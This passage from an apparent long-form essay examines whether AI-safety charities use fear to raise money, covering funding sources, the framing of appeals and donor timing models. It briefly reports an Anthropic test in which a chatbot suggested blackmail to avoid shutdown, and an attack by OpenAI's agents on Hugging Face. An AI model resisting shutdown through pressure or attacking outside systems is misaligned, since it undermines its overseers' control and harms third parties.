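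Her point about the source of the money is useful to donors, who might read warnings from five organisations and not realise that one foundation pays for most of their work. But the sum doesn't measure how much anyone spent on frightening people. By Roytburg's account, it covers efforts to study the risk as well as reduce it, and Open Philanthropy also paid for alignment research at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Totals like this are also easy to inflate, because funders often give through one another. A tally of AI safety funders on the Effective Altruism Forum carries a warning that some of the money may appear in more than one row.

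By April 2026, Sacks had left the White House and launched his own AI super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). He too raises money by warning people about a threat, but that doesn't make his claim about Weiss-Blatt's donors false.

Merve Hickok, who runs a nonprofit that promotes fairness and accountability in AI, made a different complaint in the same article, one that would hold even if every warning were accurate. She said that heavy funding of the opposing camps had polarised the field, so that policymakers see AI safety as a side to take, while AI's effects on civil rights get too little attention.

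*p(Doom) Is Stupid*, published in Breakthrough Journal in November 2026, made a more careful case. (In the field, "p(doom)" means the probability someone gives to an AI catastrophe.) Its two writers had spent much of their careers criticising environmental predictions of apocalypse, and they claimed no special knowledge of AI. They agreed that AI carries real risks, but thought that anyone predicting catastrophe should explain how it would happen and how they arrived at their probability. Most donation appeals leave out both explanations.

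### Four accusations

The charge that fundraisers use fear can mean several things, each requiring different evidence. If they invented the danger, there should be signs that they don't believe in it, or that the idea appeared when the money did. If they exaggerate it, their appeals should be more alarming than what they tell one another, or than the views of people with nothing to gain. To show that they use a real danger manipulatively, a critic has to identify what a particular message hides or misdescribes. To show that they harm the people they frighten, a critic has to find out what happened to those people. Critics often switch between these accusations without saying so.

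The weakest version of the charge is that AI companies invented the extinction argument. *The Doomsday Moat*, published in Notes from the Circus in August 2026, argued that they had made extinction part of their pitch because they couldn't deliver the returns they had promised, but it also said the industry hadn't invented the argument. Yudkowsky was writing about AI as a global catastrophic risk in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, before the present companies or valuations existed.

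Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (September 2026) described public alarm at learning that leading AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of catastrophe and put them at 10 per cent, 20 per cent or sometimes far higher. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that AI companies discourage their staff from talking about the danger, and that worried employees keep having to resign in order to speak. If the danger were a marketing idea, companies would presumably want their staff to talk about it.

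Sacks cited a poll in which 83 per cent of people in China, but only 39 per cent in the United States, thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms. He took this as evidence of "propaganda money", but the two countries differ in many other ways. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people fear things like cheating, bias and losing their jobs, not what the billionaires talk about.

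Research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety, supports Adelstein. It found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI. If donors had spent $1 billion to make Americans afraid of extinction, it would have had little effect.

Public concern about AI risk may be growing. In October 2026 Mowshowitz quoted the pollster David Shor, who reported that 64 per cent of voters thought it very or somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. But voters still ranked AI only 22nd out of 39 issues, and the poll followed a well-publicised attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face and the viral resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher. Both events probably alarmed people more than any charity's mailing did.

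### Whether appeals exaggerate

The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April that most AI experts in academia and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the human species. It gave no survey figure for "most", and the report came out before the Hugging Face attack in July. The experts' view is also compatible with Axios's reporting, since a researcher can give catastrophe a 10 per cent chance over several decades and still think nobody has shown it to be imminent.

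Among the 59 people in the field who answered the February survey, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 per cent. MIRI gives its donors a much darker view, that catastrophe is the default outcome. The two aren't strictly comparable, because MIRI is describing what happens if nobody stops the race, whereas the survey estimate includes futures in which somebody does. Still, someone who reads only MIRI's appeals could easily think its view is typical of the field.

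A movement can also exaggerate by repeating its most dramatic forecasts more often than its typical ones. A commenter on Valentine's post said that most people he knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period, much later than the dates the public usually hears. He agreed that coverage was biased towards the shortest forecasts but partly defended this, arguing that a government that takes the risk seriously has to act now if AI might come very soon.

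Someone else replied that people share short forecasts because they are striking, so those forecasts are unlikely to get the right amount of emphasis. This point applies to fundraisers too. A charity may have good reasons to plan for the shortest timeline it thinks possible, but a donor who hears only about that timeline will probably take it for the charity's best guess.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks claims that AGI is close were harmful as well as wrong. His *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* argues that the people who made them wanted to slow AI down but sped it up. Fundraisers can't control what the rich people they frighten decide to build. Valentine made a similar point to Marcus's about his own organisation, CFAR, and thought its main contribution had arguably been to help inspire Elon Musk to create OpenAI.

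A fundraiser doesn't need to exaggerate in order to justify asking for a lot of money. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, a paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, includes this calculation:

1. American policymakers value a life at roughly $10 million.
2. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth 1 per cent of $10 million, or $100,000 per person.
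3. That is more than the country's entire annual output per person.

So even someone who puts the danger at 1 per cent could favour very large spending. The calculation doesn't show that any particular charity would reduce the risk, which is usually what a donor needs to know.

### Whether the method is manipulative

The best evidence of manipulation comes from online video. The Philadelphia Inquirer described an event in Berkeley where AI safety groups coached popular video makers. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI danger, told the audience about his video on an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did poorly until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail he had found in Anthropic's research paper. It then got 10 million views. He also said that stories about AI disaster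 evoke "the most primal caveman emotion".

The new title had some basis in the research, but viewers who saw only the title may have imagined a killing rather than the test that took place. This is a fair example of what the critics mean by a message that frightens people by leaving out context.

ControlAI, a British campaign group, paid for YouTube videos with titles like "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You", and one of these videos got 1.6 million views. It also sponsored an episode of a science show presented by Hank Green, who told a newspaper that he leans towards thinking it's silly to believe AI would kill us. Paying a popular presenter is ordinary advertising as long as viewers know about it, but a viewer who assumed that Green shared the sponsor's fears would have been wrong.

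Some supporters recommend frightening people. Transformer quoted a 2023 blog post in which the writer Erik Hoel advised AI safety advocates to copy what works for climate activists, which he summed up as "panic, lobbying, and outrage". His advice was about building a movement, and it doesn't show what any charity's fundraisers did.

None of these examples is a donation appeal. The videos sought viewers, and the groups behind them spent money on them. The Future of Life Institute, a large AI safety nonprofit, had paid for 30 such projects and, according to its application form, planned to spend $100,000 a month. To use these videos as evidence about fundraising, critics would need to show that donation appeals use the same methods or that the videos lead viewers to a request for money. The appeals described earlier are more restrained than the videos, though Shapira's question about families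 has a similar emotional pull.

### Whether money explains the alarm

Defenders say that charities have little reason to frighten people for small donations, because large funders supply most of the money. The tally on the Effective Altruism Forum supports this. It lists about $400 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025, spread over 226 grants, and projects $1 billion for 2026. The average 2025 grant was about $1.8 million, roughly what MIRI's whole year-end drive raised, so a charity that cared only about money would spend its time on grant applications.

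MIRI's drive is also some evidence that fear doesn't raise much money. It raised less than a third of its target, even with a bestseller just out. We can't know what a milder appeal would have raised.

This reply doesn't work for every group. Shapira's show depends on viewers' gifts, so he has a stronger motive to keep viewers worried than a charity with a large grant does. The reply also doesn't answer the 2019 argument about short forecasts, because grantmakers too can be more willing to fund work that seems urgent, and many of them hold similar beliefs about AI.

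Coefficient Giving estimates that philanthropists spent $9 billion to $15 billion on climate change in 2023, about 20 times as much as they spent on AI safety and security in 2024. It concludes that AI safety is underfunded, though as the field's largest funder it has a stake in that conclusion. A comparison with climate change also can't show how useful the next grant would be. Still, it makes it harder to argue that AI safety funding is unusually large for a campaign about a global danger.

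Another reply is that people who warn about AI could earn more elsewhere. Jeffrey Ladish, who now runs the nonprofit Palisade Research, left Anthropic in 2022, four years before it listed on the stock market. Choices like his are evidence against personal greed, but people can also want influence or want their organisation to survive. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher, said in an expert survey quoted in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* that AI safety had put too much emphasis on fundraising and back-room deals. He added that outsiders find it hard to know how far to trust people's stated motives when those motives tend to lead to the same results as deliberate power-seeking.

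Money from AI companies might make charities sound less alarming. According to The Next Web, money for AI safety comes from the same handful of AI companies, whether as founders' shares, employees' shares or corporate budgets. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has criticised the company's safety practices, told the Inquirer that many people in the movement risked being too cosy with AI companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them much. A charity that hopes for gifts from Anthropic's newly rich staff has a reason to be polite about Anthropic. So a critic who suspects that funding distorts what charities say should also look for warnings that charities have softened.

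Adelstein also said that some wealthy people agreeing that a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it". He is right, and the same is true of any other fact about who pays. Smoke-alarm companies profit from fear of fire, but fire is still dangerous. Judging whether AI is dangerous requires looking at the evidence about AI. Facts about funding help people decide how carefully to check a charity's claims.

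### Harm to the people frightened

Commenters on Valentine's post were divided over his claim about burnout. One said that burnout was real and a big reason he had decided to take things more calmly. Another said that he had worked as hard as he knew how since about 2015, and would do the same if his timelines were five years shorter or fifteen years longer. He attributed his past burnout and depression mostly to his working environment or his own psychological mistakes. These comments come from a few self-selected people who work on the problem, so they are weak evidence of how an alarming email affects someone who gives $50 and goes back to her job.

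The appeals could harm donors more concretely by influencing their other decisions. Valentine kept hearing people in the community say there was no point in saving for retirement and question whether it was ethical to have children. Soares has reportedly paid nothing into his retirement account for ten years. He can presumably defend that choice, but a supporter might copy it after reading only a few appeals.

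Someone who had been saving $500 a month and stopped for ten years would miss $60,000 in contributions, before any growth. Most of the people who gave to Doom Debates gave $500 or less in total. These donors could lose much more by acting on a wrong forecast than they gave.

None of the charities described here advises donors to stop saving. But a fundraiser who tells people they may have only a few years left should expect some of them to act on it. She could easily tell them not to make decisions they can't reverse, which would be honest about the uncertainty.

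To find out how common this harm is, a study would have to follow donors over time, ask about their savings, health and plans, and ideally compare them with similar people who received calmer appeals. The experiments on fear discussed later mostly measure what people do soon after reading a message. Until such a long-term study is done, harm to donors is plausible but its size is unknown.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

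On 10 April 2026, at about 4 a.m., someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It set fire to a gate, and nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters. According to Fox 11 Los Angeles' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home*, he had allegedly smashed the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down and kill anyone inside.

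Federal prosecutors accused a man of travelling from Texas to kill Altman, and charged him with attempting to destroy property with explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm (U.S. Department of Justice, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026). The state charges were more serious, with two counts of attempted murder (San Francisco District Attorney's Office, *Texas Man Charged With Two Counts of Attempted Murder*, 2026). Both sets of charges are allegations.

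There is evidence that he was worried about extinction. According to the complaint, as reported in The Advocate's *Texas suspect charged in firebombing*, he was carrying a document that referred to "our impending extinction" and advocated killing. A Substack account in his name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. PauseAI disclosed in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that he had joined its public Discord forum about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. The group told Fortune (2026) that he had no role in it and that none of the messages contained an explicit call to violence, though it had flagged one as "ambiguous". KRDO carried a report that he had talked about "Luigi-ing tech CEOs" in an online exchange with podcast hosts, a reference to the man accused of killing the head of a health insurer.

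So he had come across the movement's arguments, but nobody has shown that he ever gave money, received a donation appeal or acted because of one. Fox 11 reported that it was unclear what events or content had led him from online discussion to violence.

People blamed different kinds of speech. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, blamed the rhetoric of "doomers", and that San Francisco's district attorney asked the nation to reflect on "incendiary rhetoric" about AI. Altman wrote that he had underestimated "the power of words and narratives", apparently thinking of a magazine article about him. But he also wrote that the fear and anxiety about AI were justified, according to SFist's *Young Man Who Allegedly Came From Texas to Kill Sam Altman* (2026).

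PauseAI condemned the attack, as did the Future of Life Institute in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). Earlier, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, had parted ways with John Sherman a little over two weeks after hiring him to lead its public engagement. Clips had surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to go to the labs and "burn them down". Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down.

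Transformer argued that warnings about existential danger don't reliably make people violent, since decades of warnings about climate change haven't produced the violence one might expect. That's a fair point, but climate campaigners rarely tell people that everyone may be dead within ten years, and one attacker can do great harm. The magazine also argued that political organising gives angry people a better outlet. If so, an appeal that frightens people and asks them only for money may be riskier than one that also invites them to a meeting.

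## Whether short timelines make giving now worth more

Urgent appeals usually go directly from "dangerous AI may come soon" to "give now." That inference is sometimes right, but a donor who waits a year can invest the money, and the good a dollar does may change over that year for reasons that have little to do with when AI arrives. These effects can easily be larger than the effect of the timeline.

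### What a year's delay costs

Suppose a donor has $1,000 set aside and is deciding whether to give it this December or next. Let h be the chance that money stops mattering to the cause within the year, either because the catastrophe has happened or because the danger has passed. Let r be the return she earns by investing the money, and d the fall over the year in what a dollar buys for the cause. A gift next year is then worth this multiple of a gift today:

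(1 − h) × (1 + r) × (1 − d)

Below 1 she should give now, and above 1 she should wait.

| h | r | d | Next year's gift relative to today's | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 7% | 0% | 1.04 | wait |
| 6.5% | 7% | 0% | 1.00 | no difference |
| 10% | 7% | 0% | 0.96 | give now |
| 3% | 7% | 20% | 0.83 | give now |
| 10% | 50% | 0% | 1.35 | wait |

With a 7 per cent return and no change in what a dollar buys, giving now and giving later break even when h, the yearly chance that money stops mattering, is about 6.5 per cent. If h stays at that level every year, there are about even odds that money will still matter in ten years.

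If money stopped mattering on the day AGI arrived, the February 2026 survey's median date of 2033 would put h at about 9 per cent a year, and delaying a gift by a year would reduce its value by about 3 per cent. A donor who used the year to find a charity 10 per cent better would do more good by waiting. Under Christiano's 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence within a year, next year's gift would be worth only 0.71 of today's if superintelligence made donations useless. People call both forecasts short timelines, but Christiano's gives a much stronger reason to give now.

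A percentage point of h has the same effect in the formula as a percentage point of d, but d can be much larger in practice. The donor in the fourth row of the table thinks there is only a 3 per cent chance a year that money stops mattering, yet she has a stronger reason to hurry than the donor in the third row, who thinks the chance is 10 per cent. To get the same result from h alone, she would have to put it at about 22 per cent a year, which means even odds that money stops mattering in less than three years.

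A timeline claim is about h, and most window claims are about d. Soares, for example, claimed a high d in his 2015 appeal for MIRI without relying on a short timeline.

But d can also be negative. According to Mowshowitz, worthy applicants to the Survival and Flourishing Fund went from scarce to plentiful between 2021 and 2025, so a donor who waited may have found better uses for her money. A fundraiser who says a dollar will do less next year needs to explain why.

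The formula makes two assumptions that matter for these appeals. The first is that h is fixed, but a campaign to slow AI down aims to lower it, and a gift that gains extra time also makes later gifts more useful. The second is that the charity spends the money at once. A charity that holds two years of expenses in reserve, as MIRI prefers to, may not spend an extra dollar for some time, so a donor who hurries to give has partly just moved her savings into the charity's account.

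### Two models that spread giving over years

A donor who writes about philanthropy and investing on the Effective Altruism Forum built a fuller model in 2021. It treats everyone who funds AI safety as a single donor with a fixed amount of capital. AGI arrives at an unknown date. If the donor has paid for enough safety research by then, the AGI is friendly; otherwise, everyone dies. Nobody knows in advance how much research is enough. The donor decides once a decade how much to spend on research and invests the rest. Any money left when a friendly AGI arrives still does some good, with each doubling of the amount adding the same benefit.

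The best rate of spending depended on the median forecast, the date by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived:

- With a median a century away, the donor should spend nothing for fifty years and then about 1 per cent of capital a year.
- With a median around 2050, spending should peak at about 3 per cent a year.
- With a median only one decade away, the donor should spend 5 per cent a year for that decade, and 1 to 2 per cent a year afterwards if AGI still hasn't come.

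The model supported the intuition the author wanted to test, that shorter timelines call for faster spending. But even with a 50% chance of AGI within ten years, its spending schedule used only about half the money in that time.

The 5 per cent figure is low in large part because the model assumes that money will still be useful in a world with friendly AGI. In an earlier draft, money left over after AGI had no value, and the model's spending was far higher each decade, sometimes the whole budget. The model also assumes that money turns into research instantly. Real research takes years, so real donors would have to start earlier. The author listed these and other simplifications, and guessed that the right spending rate was probably higher than that of funders concerned with the long-term future at the time.

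A reader asked what the model implied for people's time, which seemed scarcer than money. The author treated recruiting and training as an investment with a return of 20 per cent a year. In the simplest version of the model, with a median timeline of 2050, everyone builds up the field until 2050, and only then does about 30 per cent of each decade's labour go into research. Few people would follow that literally, but it shows how much a training programme such as AI Safety Camp depends on its graduates having time to become useful.

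In May 2026 the same author built a simpler model for his own giving. He had made a lot of money at a tech startup and put much of it in a donor-advised fund, an account whose money must go to charity but whose owner can choose when. He assumed his money would stop mattering after the singularity, the point when AI transforms the world beyond recognition. He saw arguments for giving early and for giving late, so he wanted to give the same amount every year until then.

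If he knew the singularity was five years away, he would give 20 per cent of the fund each year, and if it was ten years away, 10 per cent. If the two dates were equally likely, he would put half the money into each plan, giving 15 per cent a year for five years and then, if the singularity had not happened, 5 per cent a year for another five. He then replaced the two dates with two probability distributions of different shapes, each with a median of seven years. Both suggested giving around 20 per cent of the fund in the first year and less each year after that. He recommended redoing the calculation before every gift, since each year without a singularity changes the odds.

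The gap between 5 per cent and 20 per cent comes less from the timelines (ten years and seven) than from what happens to unspent money. Leftover money keeps some value in the first model but is wasted in the second, so the second model's donor tries to give it all in time. Neither model implies that someone with savings should give them all this December. Someone who gives $50 a month from her salary by standing order is already close to the second model's plan of equal yearly gifts.

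### Kaufman's 81 per cent

Jeff Kaufman and his wife Julia had given away half their income since 2014. In 2025 they drew on their savings to give 81 per cent, about $11,900 a month. In *Donating 80% While It Still Counts*, Kaufman (2026) wrote that transformative AI was coming very quickly and that this looked like a critical window for preventing a disaster. He added that people who had made money in the AI boom would probably soon give more, so gifts now could help set up organisations able to use that money well.

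He also explained why he was willing to part with savings. He saw roughly three possible futures. If AI goes very badly, long-term savings are mostly useless, and he'd wish he had done more. If it goes very well, the world is so rich that his family doesn't need them. Savings improve their lives only if AI turns out not to be such a big deal, which he thought was becoming unlikely. This argument applies to how much to give as well as when, because people whose savings will probably be useless to them give up less than it seems by donating.

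Kaufman estimated a chance of about 55 per cent that the world would be substantially different in 2028, mainly because of AI, but asked readers not to rely much on his numbers. The 55 per cent included 10 per cent for futures that go very badly, 10 per cent for really good ones, and 35 per cent for strange ones in which people are alive but it isn't clear that things are good.

If money stops mattering only in the very bad and very good futures, his odds give a 20 per cent chance of that over two years, or about 11 per cent a year. If it also stops mattering in the strange futures, the chance rises to about 33 per cent a year. Under the formula, with a 7 per cent return, a gift made next year is worth 0.96 times as much as one made this year in the first case and 0.72 times as much in the second, so his odds support giving soon.

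The first result is sensitive to the assumed return, though. His family's net worth rose 18 per cent after inflation in the year he was describing, mostly because of stock returns on retirement savings. If he could count on 18 per cent every year, the first case would favour waiting (1.06).

He would also be financially secure if he turned out to be wrong. By his account, the family could pay off their house and still have about $1 million saved, which together with rent from tenants would bring in around $100,000 a year before tax. He thought people shouldn't give so much that they would be destitute if they were wrong. But he had decided to stop contributing to his retirement savings, and one reader with far smaller savings wrote that the post made them slightly anxious and that they should perhaps build a solid retirement plan instead of pushing themselves to give more. A charity that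 repeated Kaufman's percentage to its donors would also need to mention the family's $1 million in savings.

### The money expected from AI companies

Kaufman had made the argument about new donors in more detail in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (December 2025). Many of Anthropic's staff share the outlook of effective altruism and might soon have a lot of money. He imagined a charity that would receive $1 million from other people this year and $10 million next year, and a donor splitting $200,000 evenly between the two years. Moving her second $100,000 forward would raise this year's funding by 9 per cent, while giving it next year would raise that year's funding by only 1 per cent.

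In the formula, that example amounts to a d of about 90 per cent, which would outweigh almost any timeline or ordinary investment return. But it assumes that the charity's income grows tenfold in a year and that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to total income. Kaufman also noted that the argument could fail if Anthropic collapsed or took a long time to go public, or if its staff preferred other causes. He regretted not having given more to 80,000 Hours before its largest funder arrived.

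Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* (2026). When Kaufman wrote, a prediction market put the median listing date at June 2027, and people were talking about a valuation of $300 billion. KSL reported that, besides the founders' pledges, the company matches gifts of shares from its roughly 5,300 employees with shares of its own. One widely shared estimate from May suggested that the leading American AI firms' valuations could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving.

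Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, projected a similar figure of roughly $40 billion a year in new American philanthropy, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). The projection covers all causes and depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public.

Even a small share of that would greatly increase funding for AI safety. Coefficient Giving alone expected to spend about $1 billion on the field in 2026, and 1 per cent of $40 billion would add $400 million a year. On Kaufman's assumption about extra dollars, and treating the $1 billion as all of the field's funding, d would be about 29 per cent, or about 67 per cent if the share were 5 per cent. Both figures would be lower if other funders' spending were counted or if the money took several years to arrive. New money would also pay people to start new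 projects, which would then need more funding.

Some observers doubt that the money will move fast. KSL quoted Kumar Garg, whose nonprofit matches funders with scientific projects, as saying that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". The historian Benjamin Soskis thinks few tech executives have managed to give away most of their wealth, but he expects the sense of peril around AI to make this group move faster.

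A LessWrong post, written before the 2026 midterm elections by someone who works on AI safety communications and policy, argued that expected delays are a reason to give now. The writer was highly confident that donors should give early, but less sure how much it would matter. The writer said large funders often take three to six months to decide on good projects and tend to expand existing organisations, so a donor who helps start a group this year could influence what they pay for later. Groups also need years to earn the trust of politicians and journalists, and recruits need time to learn the field.

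The post named a few things that small donors can do and rich ones can't. An individual can give only $7,000 directly to a candidate's campaign, so the number of donors matters more than their wealth. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, can't take money from the OpenAI Foundation without compromising its independence. And little of the field's money can pay for unrestricted lobbying. Kaufman has moved in the same direction, and publicly lists a $7,000 donation to a Colorado candidate in March 2026. But the election date sets the deadline for a gift like that, whatever happens in AI, and the midterms the post raised concerns about are now over.

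For a small donor reading an appeal in December 2026, the expected money strengthens the request of a new group that needs a few months' salaries to produce something it can show larger funders. A thousand gifts of $50 would pay one person for much of a year. The expected money weakens the request of an established charity that expects a large grant in the spring, because a small gift may only bring forward by a few months something that would have happened anyway. A funding gap can close quickly, as MIRI's did when it received large gifts early in 2026, soon after its drive fell short.

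Some groups may never receive any of the expected AI money. Anthropic plans to put 5 per cent of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the listing price, into a public benefit fund that won't support lobbying or political giving, according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*. A commenter on *the funding conversation we left unfinished*, a post about donors with money in AI, called campaigns to stop or pause AI an obvious example of where such donors' finances could bias what the movement funds. A halt would probably lower the value of the donors' shares.

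A group campaigning for a halt can reasonably say that it needs small donors because new money from large funders will go elsewhere. But it can't also tell those donors to hurry because that money will soon make their gifts less valuable. If large funders stay away, a gift to the group may be worth about as much next year as this year, unless something else, such as an election or a very short timeline, makes earlier gifts worth more.

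### Saving for an intelligence explosion

The opposite view is that short timelines are a reason to save. Before the current AI boom, the philosopher Will MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, asked in *When should an effective altruist donate* whether a donor should save and give a larger sum later, or even borrow to give more immediately.

MacAskill returned to the question in a Forethought podcast with his colleague Tom Davidson, *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI, making progress extremely fast. MacAskill and Davidson argued that a donor who expects one should also expect extraordinary investment returns, perhaps ten to a hundred times her money. They thought most philanthropic money should go out during the explosion, when donors could pay AI systems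 to do research on biodefence or AI safety and charities would no longer struggle to hire.

On this argument, h in the formula is lower than it looks, because AGI isn't a deadline for spending, and r is very large. If money grows tenfold, waiting is a mistake only if the other two effects together destroy more than 90 per cent of its value, which even very short timelines might not do.

*Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, published in August 2026 by Manifund, a platform that funds charitable projects, challenged the argument on d. MacAskill had estimated that a large donor might give 5 per cent of her current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029, and Manifund thought it should be 30 to 50 per cent. It mainly argued that future donors already hold AI shares, so their wealth will grow along with hers. Suppose she could give $1 billion this year, which would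 be half of all funding. If she waits until it has grown to $10 billion, the $100 billion a year that other people are waiting to give will have grown to $1 trillion a year, and her share will be about 1 per cent.

The size of that drop depends on how much of the money goes to the same cause. If AI safety received 5 per cent of Berger's $40 billion, that would be $2 billion a year. If that also grew tenfold, to $20 billion, her $10 billion would be a third of the total. Waiting would still be a mistake on Manifund's measure, share of funding, but a much smaller one. The measure is also open to question, since it assumes that donors do no more good in total in a year when they spend $1 trillion than in a year when they spend $2 billion.

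Manifund also argued that organisations need time to work out what to do and earn trust, and that donors need practice before giving away huge sums. It objected that if AI systems are running foundations, people have already lost much of their influence. MacAskill partly agreed. He thought that spending now in ways that let donors give more effectively at the crucial moment would often look best, and he worried that philanthropy might depend on slow, real-world learning that no amount of AI labour could speed up. Manifund has an interest in the answer, since one of its suggestions for spending money quickly was to give $100 million to its own grants programme.

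The promised returns are doubtful too. A commenter on the post said that if such high returns were easy to find, everyone able to take the advice should be starting a trading firm instead. In a discussion of the May 2026 giving model, one reader expected 50 to 100 per cent a year from hedge funds that bet on AI, based on their past performance. The model's author replied that stocks which do especially well for three to five years have tended to lag afterwards. High returns are also most likely if AI advances very fast, which is when a donor is most likely to run out of time to use them.

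Part of the dispute is about values. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that MacAskill thinks some futures in which humanity survives are far better than others. A donor who agrees has a reason to save money to influence what happens after the danger of extinction. A harsher critic thought saved money would be nearly useless, because by then people would either be dead, have lost control, or be succeeding with plenty of funds. He added that buying shares in AI companies might speed up the problem the donor wants to solve.

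Very little of this applies to someone with $200 to give. The podcast's summary lists as a topic why the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. A likely reason is that a billionaire who gives money away quickly will run out of good projects to fund, while a small donor can give to one good project without much reducing its need for more money.

### Which timeline to plan for

An appeal may also argue that a donor should give as if AI will come soon even if she isn't sure, because her money would matter most in that case. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note by MacAskill and Mia Taylor, examined this argument. They used "leverage" to mean the impact a given strategy would have if a particular timeline turned out to be true, regardless of how likely that timeline is.

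MacAskill and Taylor consider three scenarios, in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. People who favour concentrating on the earliest usually argue that fewer people are working on it and that the risk of AI taking over is higher. MacAskill and Taylor replied that later dates give the field time to grow and to understand the problem better. They also estimated, very roughly, that if humanity avoids an AI takeover, the future is worth 30 to 50 per cent more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, mostly because a sudden change makes it easier for a handful of people to seize power. A gift would therefore have to reduce the risk 30 to 50 per cent more in the 2027 scenario than in the 2035 one to do as much good.

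MacAskill and Taylor thought that experienced researchers and policymakers who could start at once should perhaps concentrate on short timelines. They thought funders should probably focus on timelines closer to 2035, because shorter ones would leave little time to start projects and train people. Their numerical estimates are weak evidence, since they said that making them on a different day could easily have reversed their order.

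Their advice to funders also fits small donors badly, because it rests on the difficulty of spending tens of billions of dollars quickly, which someone giving a few hundred dollars doesn't face. Another writer on the forum argued that work aimed at short timelines usually stays useful if AI takes longer, whereas work aimed at long timelines is less useful if AI comes early. If so, a small donor who is unsure about timelines has some reason to prefer work that produces results soon. But that is a reason to choose one kind of work over another, and it gives little guidance on when to give.

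### From "give soon" to "give to us"

A donor who accepts every premise of the case for giving soon still has to choose a charity. A high h or d in the formula applies to every group working on the problem, so an appeal that is mostly about timelines does little to show that the charity's work is worth funding.

Short timelines also reduce the value of work that is slow to produce results. According to MacAskill and Taylor, reaching out to high-school students and backing candidates for junior political offices, for example, are much more valuable if AI takes longer. They thought short timelines favoured detailed plans for reducing risk with techniques that are ready to use.

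Two projects would be equally valuable if finished in time, but one needs three months and the other four years. If h, the chance that time runs out in a given year, is 3 per cent, the quick project has a 99 per cent chance of finishing in time and the slow one 89 per cent. If h is 30 per cent, the quick project's chance falls only to 91 per cent, but the slow one's falls to 24 per cent.

So the belief that makes a gift urgent can make a particular charity a poor choice. At an h of 30 per cent and a 7 per cent return, a donor who gives to the slow project today gets 0.24 of the value her gift would have if time were certain. If she waits a year, finds the quick project and gives to that, she gets 0.69. Giving to the quick project today would get her 0.91, but most of the gain over the slow project comes from choosing the quick one.

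## What happens to credibility when a predicted date passes

Some people who take AI risk seriously wish their allies were more careful about confident predictions. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), an essay about the founder of MIRI, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low-to-mid single digits, which he called extremely high. But he thought that expressing near-certainty of doom without clear justification can lead others to dismiss the subject, and can make the field look irrational or cultish to people who might otherwise have joined it. He added that nobody should understate their real level of concern to avoid this.

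Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind LessWrong, thinks there are good reasons to publicise the shortest forecasts, but expects many people to come away believing that the field confidently predicted them. If the predicted dates then pass, he expects "social conflict and unfortunate social accounting". Charities are especially exposed because they write to the same people every year, and some will remember the previous appeal.

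### Yudkowsky's early dates

Garfinkel's essay collects predictions by Eliezer Yudkowsky that Garfinkel considers dramatic and overconfident. Up to 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky argued that transformative nanotechnology would probably arrive suddenly and would wipe out humanity by default. He guessed it would arrive "no later than 2010". As Garfinkel understands it, this belief was a large part of why the institute that became MIRI was founded, with the original aim of building a superintelligence before anyone could misuse nanotechnology. In 2001 Yudkowsky expected his small team's AI to surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

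Both predictions failed, but they are weak evidence about Yudkowsky's present views. Garfinkel admitted that he deliberately picked bad predictions and that a full survey would look better. He also thought there was about a 50 per cent chance he would later want to correct something in the essay. Yudkowsky has disavowed everything he wrote before 2003, but Garfinkel used the nanotechnology example anyway because it so closely resembles Yudkowsky's current belief about AI. In both cases, a very clever person is far more confident than others that a new technology will soon kill everyone. Reflecting later on the discussion, Garfinkel said he would either drop his overall claim about how far to defer to Yudkowsky or defend it more explicitly.

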